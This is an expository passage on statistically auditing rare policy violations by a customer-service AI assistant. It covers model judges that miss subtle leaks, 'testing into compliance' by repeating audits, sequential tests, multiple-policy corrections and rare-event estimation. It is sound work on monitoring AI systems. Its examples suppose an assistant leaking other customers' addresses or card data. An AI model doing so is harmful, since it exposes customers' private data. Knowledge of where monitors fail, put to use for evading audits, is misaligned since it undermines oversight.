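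If the true violation rate is 0.1%, people would have to read about 50,000 random replies to find the 50 violations for the labelled set, which is far more work than the audit itself. Companies are therefore likely to write example violations or collect notorious ones, and these tend to be obvious.

Suppose the judge catches 95% of obvious leaks, such as a printed card number, but only 20% of leaks that look like ordinary replies, such as a delivery address that belongs to a different customer. A test set with 40 obvious leaks and 10 subtle ones gives a sensitivity of 80%. If only a fifth of real leaks are obvious, the sensitivity in use is 35%, and the upper bound on the leak rate after a clean audit of 3,000 replies is 0.285%. The 66.3% lower bound on sensitivity does not account for this difference in mix, because it allows only for chance within the test set. A larger test set with the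 same mix would not help either.

Evidence from a working product suggests that mislabeling is a realistic worry. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) compared the automatic checks on a coffee brand's ordering assistant with a thorough human review. The checks did best on faults visible in a single reply, such as an invented statistic or an answer in the wrong language. They mostly missed faults that are visible only across several messages, such as an item in the basket that the customer never ordered. A leaked address is often the second kind of fault, since recognizing the leak requires knowing whose address it is.

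In one batch of 100 test conversations, the assistant's automatic pass-or-fail check failed none, while human reviewers confirmed 23 distinct defects. Much of the fault lay outside the judge model. In a set of 220 conversations, the judge wrote notes about suspected bugs in 125, but the pass-or-fail result did not depend on its notes or scores. An auditor should therefore measure the sensitivity, s, of the whole procedure, from the reply to the recorded label. If s is zero, no correction can help, because u/s is undefined.

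Giving the judge the customer's account details may not correct its mislabeling. In *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (2026), most of the safety judges tested kept the same verdict on a large majority of samples after receiving extra context.

A new version of the assistant can change the sensitivity as well. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) had a model judge mark two other models' answers to biology questions. The judge's sensitivity plus its specificity minus 1 was 0.09 for one model's answers and 0.38 for the other's. The Rogan–Gladen formula divides by this figure, so using one model's figure for another can badly distort the result. In one of Fiedler's comparisons, doing so made the better model look worse, with an interval that excluded the true value. The company should measure its judge's sensitivity and specificity again for each version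 of the assistant.

### Reading some of what the judge passed

Direct evidence about missed violations comes only from the replies the judge did not flag. Suppose the judge screens all one million replies and flags 10,000. People read every flagged reply, plus 3,000 chosen at random from the other 990,000, and find no violations among those 3,000. The exact upper bound on the violation rate among unflagged replies is 0.0998%, so the judge missed at most 988 violations at 95% confidence. This bound holds whatever the judge's sensitivity, as long as the human readers are right. Adding the violations confirmed among the flagged replies gives a bound for the whole month.

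The same reading also lets us check the judge's sensitivity. If people confirmed 800 violations among the flagged outputs and the judge missed at most 988, it caught at least 800 of 1,788, or about 45%. This is lower than the 80% from planted violations, but it is based on real violations.

This is an inefficient way to get a low bound. People read 13,000 replies, and the bound on the misses alone is nearly as high as the 998 they would get from a clean sample of 3,000 without a judge. But the company finds most of its leaks and can correct them.

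Reading only the unflagged replies that the judge was unsure about saves effort, but it can miss violations that the judge confidently passed. Wu, Nair and colleagues (2026) show this problem in *Pro-Active Inference* with 142,404 card transactions, of which 223 (about 0.16%) were fraudulent. Their model gave 39 of the 223 a fraud probability below 1%, and methods that chose transactions for labelling mainly by the model's uncertainty tended to leave such cases out. When these methods labelled 2.5% of the transactions, or about 3,560, their nominal 95% intervals contained the true rate only 63% to 82% of the time. With labels drawn uniformly at random, coverage was 92%, still below 95% because the intervals relied on a bell curve and the sample held only five or six frauds on average. An exact bound on a random sample avoids both the biased selection and the bell-curve approximation.

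Reviewers should preferably not know which replies the judge flagged. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* used a labelling form that displayed the judge's verdict, and acknowledges that this biases people's labels towards that verdict. Mixing flagged and unflagged replies together avoids the problem.

### Many machine labels and a few human ones

Much of the recent work on model judges tries to get by with far fewer human labels. A popular method is prediction-powered inference, or PPI. It starts from the judge's flagged share over the whole data set and adds a correction from a small random subset that people have also labelled. With 1 for a violation and 0 for an acceptable reply, the basic version is

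estimate = flagged share + average of (human label − judge label) in the subset

Arawjo's evalstats package applies PPI to standard statistical tests. In about 3.7 million simulated trials with biased and noisy judges, the corrected tests gave false positives at close to the intended 5% rate, while tests on uncorrected judge scores often gave far more. With yes-or-no labels, uncorrected tests could still give false positives about 37% of the time when the judge agreed well with people, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.81 (a measure of agreement beyond chance, on which 1 is perfect). In an example with real student essays, the average scores from six model judges appeared to differ clearly between essay topics (p = 0.0002). Neither the trained human raters' scores nor the corrected test showed a significant difference.

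The package recommends at least 30 human labels per condition, which is too few when violations are rare. At a rate of 0.1%, a random set of 30 replies contains no violation 97% of the time. If the judge also flags none of the 30, the correction is zero and the package treats the judge as perfect. A judge that never flagged anything would pass this test. Arawjo acknowledges that the package has no safeguard against complete agreement, and suggests adding two imaginary items, one false flag and one miss. With only 30 real labels, this makes the interval several percentage points wide, which is too wide to establish a limit of 0.1%.

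*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) instead uses the Rogan–Gladen correction, with an interval that allows for uncertainty in both the audit and the judge's accuracy. In simulations with 1,000 judge labels and 200 human labels, at 21 true rates from 0% to 100%, the interval's coverage stayed close to 95%. One advantage over PPI here is that the labelled set can contain a much higher share of violations than the log, provided the judge misses violations and wrongly flags compliant outputs at the same rates in both. Planted violations and Fiedler's results are reasons to doubt that those rates will match.

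They also asked when a judge is worth using at all, if people could spend the same effort labelling a random sample directly. With unlimited judge labels, a large human-labelled set, and a sensitivity and specificity both equal to q, the judge gives a more precise estimate only if

p × (1 − p) ≥ q(1 − q)/(2q − 1)²

For a judge that is right 99% of the time on both kinds of reply, this requires a violation rate between about 1% and 99%. At a rate of 0.1%, q would have to be about 99.9%. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) found PPI-type methods more efficient than Rogan–Gladen for yes-or-no labels, but that gain can't make up for a human-labelled set that contains no violations.

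*Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) describes the method closest to an audit. It uses a large set of judge labels and a small human-labelled set to test whether a model's failure rate is below a tolerated rate. The test lowers the maximum flagged rate at which a model can pass, to allow for error in estimating how often the judge mislabels outputs. In a simulation with a tolerated rate of 25%, 100 human labels and 10,000 judge labels, the test kept the chance of passing a bad system to about 5%.

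With a tolerated rate of 0.1% and the company's judge, the same formula is impractical. For even a perfect assistant to have a 50% chance of passing, people would have to label about 43,000 acceptable replies to estimate the judge's specificity precisely enough, no matter how many replies the judge labelled. Feng and colleagues warn that their bell-curve approximation may be imprecise for rare failures, and suggest using exact bounds instead.

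When the violation rate is near zero, a model judge is better used as a filter. People check the outputs it flags, and the auditor applies exact bounds to the confirmed count and the judge's sensitivity. PPI and Rogan–Gladen are more useful for measuring common behaviour, such as overlong replies.

### When the policy has two readings

Two experts can label the same output differently without either making an error. Suppose the assistant tells a customer, "Your parcel is with your neighbour at number 12," and the neighbour is also a customer. One expert says this reveals another customer's personal data, while the other says it is ordinary delivery information. Both readings are defensible under the policy's wording.

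The violation rate depends on how the policy is read. If the month contains 200 undisputed leaks and 1,300 replies about neighbours, the rate is 0.02% on the narrow reading and 0.15% on the broad one. With a tolerated rate of 0.1%, the assistant complies only on the narrow reading, and neither a larger sample nor a better judge can resolve the difference.

Treating the difference between the narrow and broad readings as judge error is a mistake. A judge that applied the narrow reading perfectly would appear to have a sensitivity of only 13%, because it would catch 200 of the 1,500 violations on the broad reading. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025) examines items with more than one correct rating. Common validation methods selected a judge that performed 34% worse than the one selected by a method that allowed for several correct ratings.

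Judges can differ widely on the same outputs. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) asked three models whether 5,000 responses complied with OpenAI's published rules for its models. The requests were designed to bring values into conflict, so they were harder than ordinary traffic. One judge flagged 48.1% of the responses, and the others flagged 35.5% and 36.5%. Most of the disagreements came from different interpretations of the rules rather than oversights. *SpecEval* (2025) also found that two judges' scores for the same model under the same rules could differ by more than 0.09, and recommends combining several judges. Combining judges evens out their individual quirks, but averaging across two interpretations of the rules doesn't give the violation rate under either one.

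The company can look for such gaps before the audit. *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (Dong, Thorburn and colleagues, 2026) measures a policy's ambiguity by asking a varied group of raters whether it permits each of a set of concrete cases. If x is the average verdict on a case, from 0 for "prohibited" to 1 for "permitted", the case scores 4x(1 − x). The score is 0 when everyone gives the same clear answer and 1 when opinion is evenly split, and the policy's score is the average over all cases. Scores are comparable only between policies tested on the same cases by the same raters, which is enough for choosing between two drafts. The company could have its staff judge a few dozen borderline replies under each draft, then add a ruling for every case on which they disagree.

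If the company can't settle on one reading of the policy before sampling, the auditor should label every reply under both the narrow and broad readings and report a bound for each. Any reply that breaks the policy on the narrow reading also breaks it on the broad one, so the broad bound is never lower than the narrow one. If the broad bound is within the tolerated rate, the assistant passes on both readings.

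## What happens when an audit is extended, repeated or split over many policies?

The exact bound assumes that the auditor fixes the sample size, draws one sample and reports whatever it contains. A company that has just failed an audit will want to do something else, such as reading more replies, ordering a second audit, or fixing the fault and trying again.

### Auditing until one sample is clean

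Suppose the assistant's true violation rate is exactly the tolerated 0.1%, and the company may order a fresh audit of 2,995 replies after every failure. Each audit has a 5% chance of being clean, so the chance of a false pass grows with each attempt, to 22.6% after five and 51% after 14. Hidden redraws of the sample have the same effect, but here every audit can be honest and public, as long as people look only at the last one.

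Drug makers face the same temptation to repeat a laboratory test until it passes and then disregard the failures. *Investigating Out-of-Specification (OOS) Test Results for Pharmaceutical Production* (2022), guidance from the US drug regulator, the FDA, condemns this practice as "testing into compliance". Under the guidance, firms should fix the maximum number of retests in advance, report every result, and discard a failed result only if they can document an event in the test that caused it. By that standard, the company could discard an audit because someone loaded the wrong month's log, but not because the audit found a leak.

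A plan can allow several attempts if each audit must meet a higher confidence level. With up to five audits at 99% confidence each, the chance that any of them gives a false pass is at most 4.9%, and each audit needs 4,603 clean replies.

### Extending an audit that found something

Extending a failed audit, like starting again, makes a system at the tolerated rate more likely to pass, even though the auditor still counts the violations already found. Suppose the auditor finds one violation in 2,995 replies, then reads 1,747 more and finds none. The total is one violation in 4,742 replies, which would have passed if the auditor had planned to read that many from the start. But the extension gives a system at the tolerated rate a second chance, which raises its probability of passing from 5.0% to 7.6%. If the auditor would also extend to a total of 6,294 replies after a second violation, the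 probability rises to 9.4%.

Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026) point out in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* that a tester who keeps checking an ordinary test and stops at the first favourable result is certain to get one eventually, even if the hypothesis under test is true. Medical statisticians calculated decades ago how much a limited number of looks raises the error rate. According to the James Lind Library's *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis*, McPherson showed that ten looks at accumulating trial data raise a 5% error rate to nearly 20%. With ten looks, testing at 1.07% each time brings the total back to 5%.

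### Which earlier trials still count?

All earlier trials count if the model, its settings and the customers' messages have not changed. If the first audit found one violation in 2,995 replies and the second found none in another 2,995, the combined evidence is one violation in 5,990. If the company ignores the first audit when judging the second, a system at the tolerated rate has a 9.7% chance of passing at least one of them. If the second audit instead passes only when the two together contain at most one violation, the chance is 5.7%. This is still above 5% because the first audit alone already gave such a system a 5% chance of passing.

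The company's monthly audits are different because each one bounds the violation rate for a new month, so no month's result replaces another's. But if the true rate were just above the clean-audit bound all year, there would be about a 46% chance that at least one of the twelve bounds was too low.

**The company has repaired a fault.** Littlewood and Wright (1997), in *Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software*, considered this problem for software that shuts down a nuclear reactor. The target was 99% confidence that the software would fail on fewer than one demand in 1,000, which takes 4,603 demands without a failure. If the software failed, engineers would fix the fault, and one proposal was to make the repaired software pass the same test again. This would ignore the earlier failure, and an early failure is evidence of poor software. The proposal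 is therefore less cautious than it seems, even though it also gives the software no credit for its earlier successes.

Littlewood and Wright count every demand, before and after the repair. With one failure, the total needed is 6,636. A failure on the 1,000th demand therefore requires 5,636 more clean ones, which is harder than the original test, while a failure on the 4,000th requires only 2,636. At the company's 95% confidence, the total after one violation is 4,742, so a leak in the 500th reply would require 4,242 more clean replies.

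These totals have two weaknesses. First, like the extended audit, they give the system several chances to pass, and each extra chance raises the probability of a false pass further above the stated α. Littlewood and Wright justify the totals by a Bayesian calculation, which is unaffected by the stopping rule but does not provide the guarantee about repeated audits. Second, Littlewood and Wright themselves prefer a stricter test, based on the probability that the software will handle a given number of future demands without failing. Under that test, a repaired system always faces a longer run than it did at first. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, make the general point that an assumption that is cautious for one claim need not be cautious for another.

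The other weakness is the assumption that the repair did no harm. Littlewood and Wright concede that a bad fix could make the software worse by any amount, and that their model leaves this out. Whether the assumption is safe for the assistant depends on the kind of repair. A filter that can only replace a reply with a refusal can't create a leak, so replies that complied before the repair would still comply, and the auditor can count them. Retraining the model or rewriting its instructions can change any reply, so the earlier clean replies provide little evidence about the repaired system.

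**The company has released a new version.** Engineers usually believe that a new version is at least as good as the old one. Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, calculate how much this belief is worth. If the old failure rate is known to be pA, and the assessor is confident to degree c that the new system is no worse, the expected failure rate of the new one could be as high as

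1 − (1 − pA) × c

For an old rate of 0.05% and 99% confidence, that is 1.05%, or 21 times the old rate. Nearly all of it comes from the 1% chance that the new version is worse, because in that case its violation rate could be as high as 100%.

Littlewood and colleagues also show that it isn't safe to reuse beliefs about the old version for the new one, even if the new one is certain to be better. Suppose the old version was equally likely to have a violation rate of 0.001% or 1%. A clean audit of 2,995 replies would practically rule out 1%, leaving an expected rate of 0.001%. Suppose the new version lowers the worse of the two possible rates from 1% to 0.05%. A clean audit of the same size can't rule out 0.05%, because a system with that rate would pass 22% of the time. The expected rate after the audit is therefore about 0.010%, ten times higher than for the old version, although the new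 version is at least as good in both cases.

The company could test directly whether behaviour has changed. *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (Richter, He and colleagues, 2024) presents a test that compares a modified model with its earlier version and raises an alarm if the difference exceeds a chosen tolerance. The test detected changes in toxicity and translation quality with hundreds of prompts, but that is too few for anything as rare as a leak. The safest course for a new version is to start the count again.

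### A test that allows constant checking

An auditor who wants to look at the count after every reply needs a different calculation. A likelihood-ratio process compares two rates as the evidence comes in: the tolerated rate p0, and a lower rate p1 that the auditor hopes the system achieves. After n replies with k violations, the ratio is

M = [p1ᵏ × (1 − p1)ⁿ⁻ᵏ] / [p0ᵏ × (1 − p0)ⁿ⁻ᵏ]

The likelihood ratio for a violation rate of p1 = 0.05% against p0 = 0.1% starts at 1. Every compliant reply multiplies it by 0.9995/0.999, or about 1.0005, and every violation halves it.

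Suppose the true rate is p0. The average multiplier is then 0.999 × (0.9995/0.999) + 0.001 × 0.5, which is exactly 1. If the true rate is higher, violations are more common and the average is below 1. The ratio therefore behaves like the money of a gambler who starts with $1 and plays a game that is at best fair. If the gambler always stops on reaching $20, the average amount at the end can't be more than $1, so at most one gambler in 20 gets there. Ville's inequality states this in general:

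P(M ever reaches 1/α) ≤ α, if p ≥ p0

The bound holds over all the checks together, so the auditor can check the ratio after each reply and pass the system as soon as the ratio reaches 20. A system that breaks the policy at or above the tolerated rate still has at most a 5% chance of passing. In the following run, the 1,500th and 5,000th replies break the policy.

| Replies read | Violations so far | Ratio M |
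|---|---|---|
| 1,499 | 0 | 2.12 |
| 1,500 | 1 | 1.06 |
| 4,999 | 1 | 6.10 |
| 5,000 | 2 | 3.05 |
| 8,760 | 2 | 20.0 (pass) |

Recent papers on AI auditing often call such a ratio an e-process. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026) defines an e-process as a non-negative running quantity whose expected value is at most 1 no matter when the tester stops, if the hypothesis being tested is true.

The auditor has to choose p1 in advance. At p1 = 0, the ratio reaches 20 after 2,995 clean replies, but a single violation sets it to zero permanently. This extreme case of the running test is the ordinary clean audit. With a higher p1, the test takes longer when there are no violations, but each violation lowers the ratio less.

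### From a running test to a running bound

A test gives only a pass or a fail, so to get a bound, the auditor runs the same kind of test for every possible violation rate at once and keeps the rates whose ratios have not reached 20. The result is a confidence sequence, an idea that *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences* (Howard, Ramdas and colleagues, 2018) traces to Darling and Robbins in 1967. *Confidence Horizons* (2026) distinguishes a confidence sequence from an ordinary interval by where the guarantee places the words "for all n". A 95% confidence sequence has at least a 95% chance of being correct at all sample sizes together, while an ordinary 95% bound has at least that chance at each sample size taken separately.

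The auditor can also avoid betting on a single p1 by averaging the numerator of the ratio over many values. If the weights follow a Beta distribution with parameters 1 and 3,000, which favours rates of a few hundredths of a percent, the running bound after n clean replies is

u = 1 − [α × 3,000/(3,000 + n)]^(1/n)

For 3,000 clean replies this gives an upper bound of 0.123%, compared with 0.0998% for the fixed plan. The table shows how many replies each method needs to bring the upper bound below a tolerated rate of 0.1%.

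| Violations found | Fixed plan that allows exactly this many | Running test with p1 = 0.05% | Running bound with averaged p1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,995 | 5,987 | 3,815 |
| 1 | 4,742 | 7,374 | 6,370 |
| 2 | 6,294 | 8,760 | 8,539 |
| 5 | 10,511 | 12,919 | 14,164 |

The running bound needs 27% to 36% more replies than the fixed plan. However, each row compares it with a fixed plan that allows the right number of violations, which nobody knows beforehand. An auditor who planned for none and found one would have to fail the system at 2,995 replies, but with the running bound could still pass it at 6,370.

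Wald (1945), in *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*, added a lower limit, at which the tester stops and decides the other way. If this limit is set so that an assistant with a violation rate of 0.05% passes 80% of the time, the running test needs about 13,600 of that assistant's replies on average, while the fixed plan with similar power needs 19,439. Wald and Wolfowitz proved that, for two given rates and given error probabilities, no other test needs fewer observations on average. The saving is an average, so the company can't know in advance how long any one audit will take.

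General-purpose formulas can need far more samples when violations are rare. Howard and colleagues developed confidence sequences for many kinds of data and found that they could stay less than twice as wide as the usual intervals. But some simple versions don't adjust for how little the labels vary when violations are rare. *Chance-Constrained Inference for Hallucination Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026) uses one of these to decide when to stop sampling a model's answers. After 3,000 clean answers, its 95% bound would be 3.2%, and reaching 0.1% would take about 3.4 million clean answers. In *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting* (2020), Waudby-Smith and Ramdas avoid this problem by using bets that adapt to the variance of the data. Their method also covers sampling without replacement, as from a fixed log.

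### Running tests in AI audits

These tests are quick when the difference they look for is large. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) uses one to check whether a provider has secretly sent 30% of requests to a different model. The test needed about 28 queries on average to detect a model of another size from the same family and 68 to detect an unrelated model. When only the temperature setting differed, it raised an alarm within 200 queries in about 1% of runs. A running test of this kind is inconclusive until it finishes.

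*When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (2026) applies the idea after release. Developers audit some of the changes they shipped based on test scores and update the running test after each result. The test is designed to keep the chance of ever raising a false alarm to at most 5%, and in simulations it was 2.5%.

Zhou and colleagues also let the auditor choose each test case based on earlier results. Their ratios remain valid, and the auditor can sometimes reach a conclusion after 20 cases. But the method tests whether the system performs badly on some sizeable group of inputs, and Zhou and colleagues stress that arbitrarily chosen cases can't test average performance. A violation rate is an average, so an auditor measuring one may decide freely when to stop, but not which replies to read.

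### Twenty policies

Suppose the company has twenty policies, on topics such as personal data, medical advice and insults, and the auditor reports a 95% bound for each. Every bound has up to a 5% chance of being too low. If the errors were independent and each had the full 5% chance, all twenty bounds would hold only 36% of the time.

The Bonferroni correction divides α by the number of bounds, just as the stratified audit split it between two. If each of 20 bounds has 99.75% confidence, all of them hold at least 95% of the time, whether or not their errors are related. For a tolerated rate of 0.1%, the required violation-free sample grows from 2,995 replies to 5,989. It doubles because the sample size is proportional to the logarithm of α, and 0.05/20 equals 0.05². With 100 policies, the sample grows to only 7,598 replies.

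These figures apply only if the judge checks every reply against all the policies. Bounding the violation rate separately for each user group requires more replies, because a reply to a Spanish-speaking customer provides no evidence about the rate for Polish-speaking customers. Twenty language groups would need 5,989 replies each, or about 120,000 in all.

The correction is unnecessary in the common case where the assistant passes only if it passes on every policy. Testing each policy at 95% confidence is then enough, because an assistant that is over the limit on even one policy passes that policy's test at most 5% of the time. The correction is needed when the company wants to rely on all the separate bounds, or to announce whichever policies passed.

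The auditor can also count a reply as a violation if it breaks any of the twenty policies, and bound the rate of such replies. If 3,000 replies break none of the policies, that rate is at most 0.0998% at 95% confidence. No single policy's violation rate can exceed the rate of any violation, so the same bound holds for all twenty policies at once without a correction. Separate Bonferroni bounds from the same sample would each be about 0.20%.

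Separate bounds are tighter once violations turn up under several policies. If five policies have one violation each, in five different replies, the bound on the combined rate is 0.35%. With the correction, the separate bounds are about 0.27% for those five and 0.20% for the other fifteen. A combined rate also can't be used to enforce different limits for minor and grave violations.

More policies also make it harder for a good system to pass. Suppose the assistant breaks each of the twenty policies in 0.001% of replies and never breaks two in the same reply. The chance of finding no violations is 55% in a sample of 2,995 replies, but only 30% in a sample of 5,989.

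A tester monitoring for faults reverses the hypothesis, assuming that the system works and looking for evidence that it does not. In *Global Sequential Testing for Multi-Stream Auditing*, Bharti, Pal and Sulam (2026) monitor many groups at once with tests that are updated as data arrive. With twenty groups, a Bonferroni correction raises the alarm threshold from 20 to 400 and uses only the evidence from the group where it is strongest. Bharti and colleagues instead combine the evidence from all the groups. Their balanced test detects a problem about as fast as Bonferroni when a few groups have one, and faster when many do.

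### Writing the plan down first

All of these methods depend on choices that the auditor makes before seeing any labels, and a reader of the final report can't tell when the auditor made them. Preregistration solves this by putting the plan on record, with a date, before the audit starts. The checklist in *Evaluation Cards* asks whether such a record is public or otherwise verifiable. For the company's audit, it should contain at least:

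- **The stopping rule.** Either a sample size and an acceptance number, or the p1, the threshold and the maximum length of a running test.
- **Further attempts.** How many audits the company may have, what happens after a repair, and a promise to publish every result.
- **Exclusions.** What the auditor does with empty replies, garbled replies and staff test accounts. Replacing a single violation as "test traffic" could turn a failed audit into a clean one.
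- **The policy list.** The wording of each policy, its tolerated rate and its share of α.
- **The judge.** The model version and instructions, and who settles disagreements.

*Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) offers a template with similar entries. It also asks researchers to disclose their pilot tests, including how many prompts they tried, because these tests take little effort to run and are easy to leave out. *Aegix Pulse* (2026), a study of a system for writing personalised content, limited the number of changes its developers could make and kept a record of all failed attempts. Once the developers had seen the final test set, they could not tune a later version on it and then present results from the same set as independent evidence.

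Registering a plan before the data exist can make it almost impossible to adjust the plan to the results. For *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026), researchers tried out their method on 14 existing models, then registered the data, settings, exclusion rules and thresholds on 25 March 2026. They ran the main test on the first eligible model released afterwards. The company could likewise register its audit plan before the month begins, when none of the replies exist.

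Plans sometimes have to change, but registering them first lets readers see the effect of the changes. *IatroBench* (2026), which tests whether models leave out clinical information that patients need, includes a table of departures from its registered plan. The plan was to exclude empty outputs and average the scores within each scenario, but the main analysis used individual responses and scored GPT-5.2's empty outputs 4 for harmful omission. The table also shows that, under the original rule, the study's first hypothesis held for all six models except GPT-5.2.

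## Can violations too rare to count be bounded?

A careful plan keeps an audit's error rate at its stated level, but it can't make the audit small. The number of violation-free replies needed grows as 1/p0, so confirming a limit of one in a million, like the one for leaked card numbers, takes about three million independent replies with no violations at 95% confidence. At one minute per reply, one person working full time would need about 25 years to read them.

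Measuring a low violation rate takes more trials than bounding it. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026) starts from the standard error of a rate estimated by simple counting, √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the failure rate and n is the number of trials. An evaluator needs about ten million trials to measure a failure rate of one in 100,000 with a standard error of a tenth of that rate.

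### What software engineers found in 1993

Engineers met this barrier long before language models. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), NASA researchers Butler and Finelli worked out what it would take to test software for uses such as aircraft control. The strictest requirement they considered was a failure probability of one in a billion for a 10-hour mission. Software that just meets it fails about once in 10 billion hours, so the first failure would take 1.14 million years on average with one copy running, or 114 years with 10,000 copies running in parallel. By the rule of three, showing with 95% confidence that software meets the requirement would take about three times as long, with no failures.

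Butler and Finelli also considered two ways around the problem. One was to fit a trend to the failure rate as programmers remove bugs, then extrapolate it. In their main example, the program failed on 98% of inputs after the first repair and 0.077% after the sixth. If the trend continued, the programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the required rate. Finding the 23rd alone would take about 340,000 years, because the last bugs hardly ever cause a failure.

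The other way was redundancy, having several teams write separate versions of the program. Multiplying the versions' failure probabilities gives a tiny number, but it is the chance that all of them fail together only if they fail independently, and no feasible experiment can confirm that at such low rates. The company would face the same difficulty with output filters. Two filters that each miss one leak in 1,000 would together miss one in a million if their misses were independent. If the same odd phrasing defeats both, they could together still miss one in 1,000.

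Littlewood and Strigini (1993) address the same problem in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. In a Bayesian calculation that treats every failure rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely beforehand, the chance that n clean trials are followed by m more is (n + 1)/(n + m + 1). After a million clean trials, the chance of another clean million is therefore only about 50%. Raising it to 95% takes 19 million clean trials.

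Testing time is less of an obstacle for an AI assistant than for an aircraft, because many copies can answer at once and each reply takes seconds. Generating three million replies is feasible, but someone or something still has to label them correctly. Butler and Finelli noted that checking an answer often takes longer than producing it.

### Three kinds of result

Researchers have since tried to learn about rare failures from far fewer labels. Their methods produce different kinds of result:

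| Method | What the auditor does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Direct counting | Labels a random sample | Guaranteed upper bound, at a stated confidence level |
| Importance sampling | Samples risky cases more often, then reweights | Estimate with modelled uncertainty |
| Tail extrapolation | Extends a trend from the worst cases in a test | Estimate with modelled uncertainty |
| Amplification | Measures a model altered to fail more, then works back | Estimate with modelled uncertainty |
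| Adding up known violations | Sums the probabilities of harmful outputs | Guaranteed lower bound |

"Modelled uncertainty" here means a margin of error that is correct only if an assumption about unseen cases is correct.

### Importance sampling

Importance sampling takes four steps:

1. The auditor chooses how often to draw each kind of case, giving risky kinds a larger share than they have in use. As before, P(x) is the share of kind x in use and Q(x) its share in the test.
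2. The auditor draws n cases according to Q and labels the replies.
3. Each violation gets the weight P(x)/Q(x), which shrinks it if the test over-represents its kind.
4. The estimate is the sum of these weights divided by n.

The estimate is right on average because the Q(x) in the sampling cancels the Q(x) in the weight. If r(x) is again the violation risk for kind x, averaging over draws gives Σ Q(x) × [P(x)/Q(x)] × r(x) = Σ P(x) × r(x), which is the violation rate in use. The stratified audit used the same weighting, but with a fixed number of replies from each group.

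Suppose the company is testing a new version of its assistant and suspects that messages mentioning another customer can trigger data leaks. These make up 0.1% of messages, and 1% of the replies to them leak data. Replies to other messages never do. The true leak rate is 0.1% × 1%, or one in 100,000 replies. The auditor tests 2,000 replies, half to messages that mention another customer and half to other messages.

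| Kind of message | Share in use | Share in test | Weight | Leaks expected in the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mentions another customer | 0.1% | 50% | 0.002 | 10 |
| All others | 99.9% | 50% | 1.998 | 0 |

With ten leaks, the estimate is 10 × 0.002/2,000, or one in 100,000, as it should be. An auditor sampling messages in their natural proportions would need to check a million replies to expect ten leaks.

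Now suppose the other messages also cause leaks, in a way nobody foresaw, 0.02% of the time. The true rate is then about 0.021%, 21 times as high as before. There is an 82% chance that the 1,000 replies to those messages contain no leak, in which case the estimate stays near one in 100,000. If they contain one, its weight of 1.998 adds 0.1 percentage points, and the estimate is about five times too high. The method is still right on average, but almost every audit is badly wrong. If the auditor had left those messages out of the test, even the average would be wrong, however large the sample.

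Importance sampling therefore doesn't lower the guaranteed upper bound. In the test with ten leaks, splitting α equally between the two kinds of message gives a combined 95% bound of 0.37%. Nearly all of that comes from the 1,000 clean replies to ordinary messages. A clean random sample of 2,000 would have given a bound of 0.15%.

The auditor can get a much tighter bound by using knowledge from outside the sample. Suppose the company's access controls prevent the assistant from seeing anyone else's data unless the message mentions another customer, and only 0.1% of messages do. Leaks can then come only from those messages. If 2,995 replies to such messages are clean, the bound is 0.1% for them and one in a million overall. The guarantee now depends on the access controls, which engineers can inspect directly.

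### Searching for the risky inputs

In the example, the auditor already knew which messages were risky. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tested methods that search for risky inputs automatically. They gave three small language models random strings of tokens and asked how often a particular token would be the model's top choice to come next. They used about 4.3 billion runs to find the true rates, which were between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Each method could then use only 65,536 runs to estimate them.

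Importance sampling did best overall, but it gives an estimate of zero if the search finds no input that triggers the output. Wu and Hilton's alternative, activation extrapolation, doesn't need such an input. In one version, they split the model's internal state on each run into two parts and combined every first part with every second part. This can turn 65,536 real states into about 4.3 billion artificial ones, but it assumes the two parts vary independently.

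Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, found that this assumption tends to produce overestimates of rare events. Their method instead works in stages, each time keeping the internal states closest to producing the target token, making varied copies of them and raising the threshold. If one state in ten passes each of six stages, the estimate is 0.1⁶, or one in a million. In its ideal form the procedure is right on average, but here the states come from a statistical model fitted to real ones, so a poor fit biases the result. When Parulekar and Liu penalised underestimates heavily, the older method could do better than theirs. An auditor worried about leaks might also prefer to penalise underestimates heavily, but a method that usually overestimates doesn't guarantee an upper bound.

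Kim and colleagues' study, from May 2026, uses observed failures to choose which problems to sample next. They wrote nine templates for school mathematics problems, each with about 100,000 variants that differ in names and numbers, and gave them to three models. A model failed a problem if its majority answer over several attempts was wrong. Failures were highly concentrated. In a problem about juggling balls, 82% of one model's failures involved the fraction 2/7. The sampling method starts with all variants equally likely and, over ten rounds, makes the values that occur in failed problems more likely to be drawn. At least 10% of the draws in the final test are ordinary random draws, so no failure can get a weight above ten.

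The largest gain was for Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on one template, where the method needed 156 times fewer trials than direct counting for an equally narrow interval. Most gains were far smaller. With the most attempts per problem and 10% ordinary draws, the median gain across 17 pairs of model and template was about 4.6 times, and one pair showed no gain. The method helps little when failures are spread out, and may help less when each problem gets a single answer, as in customer use.

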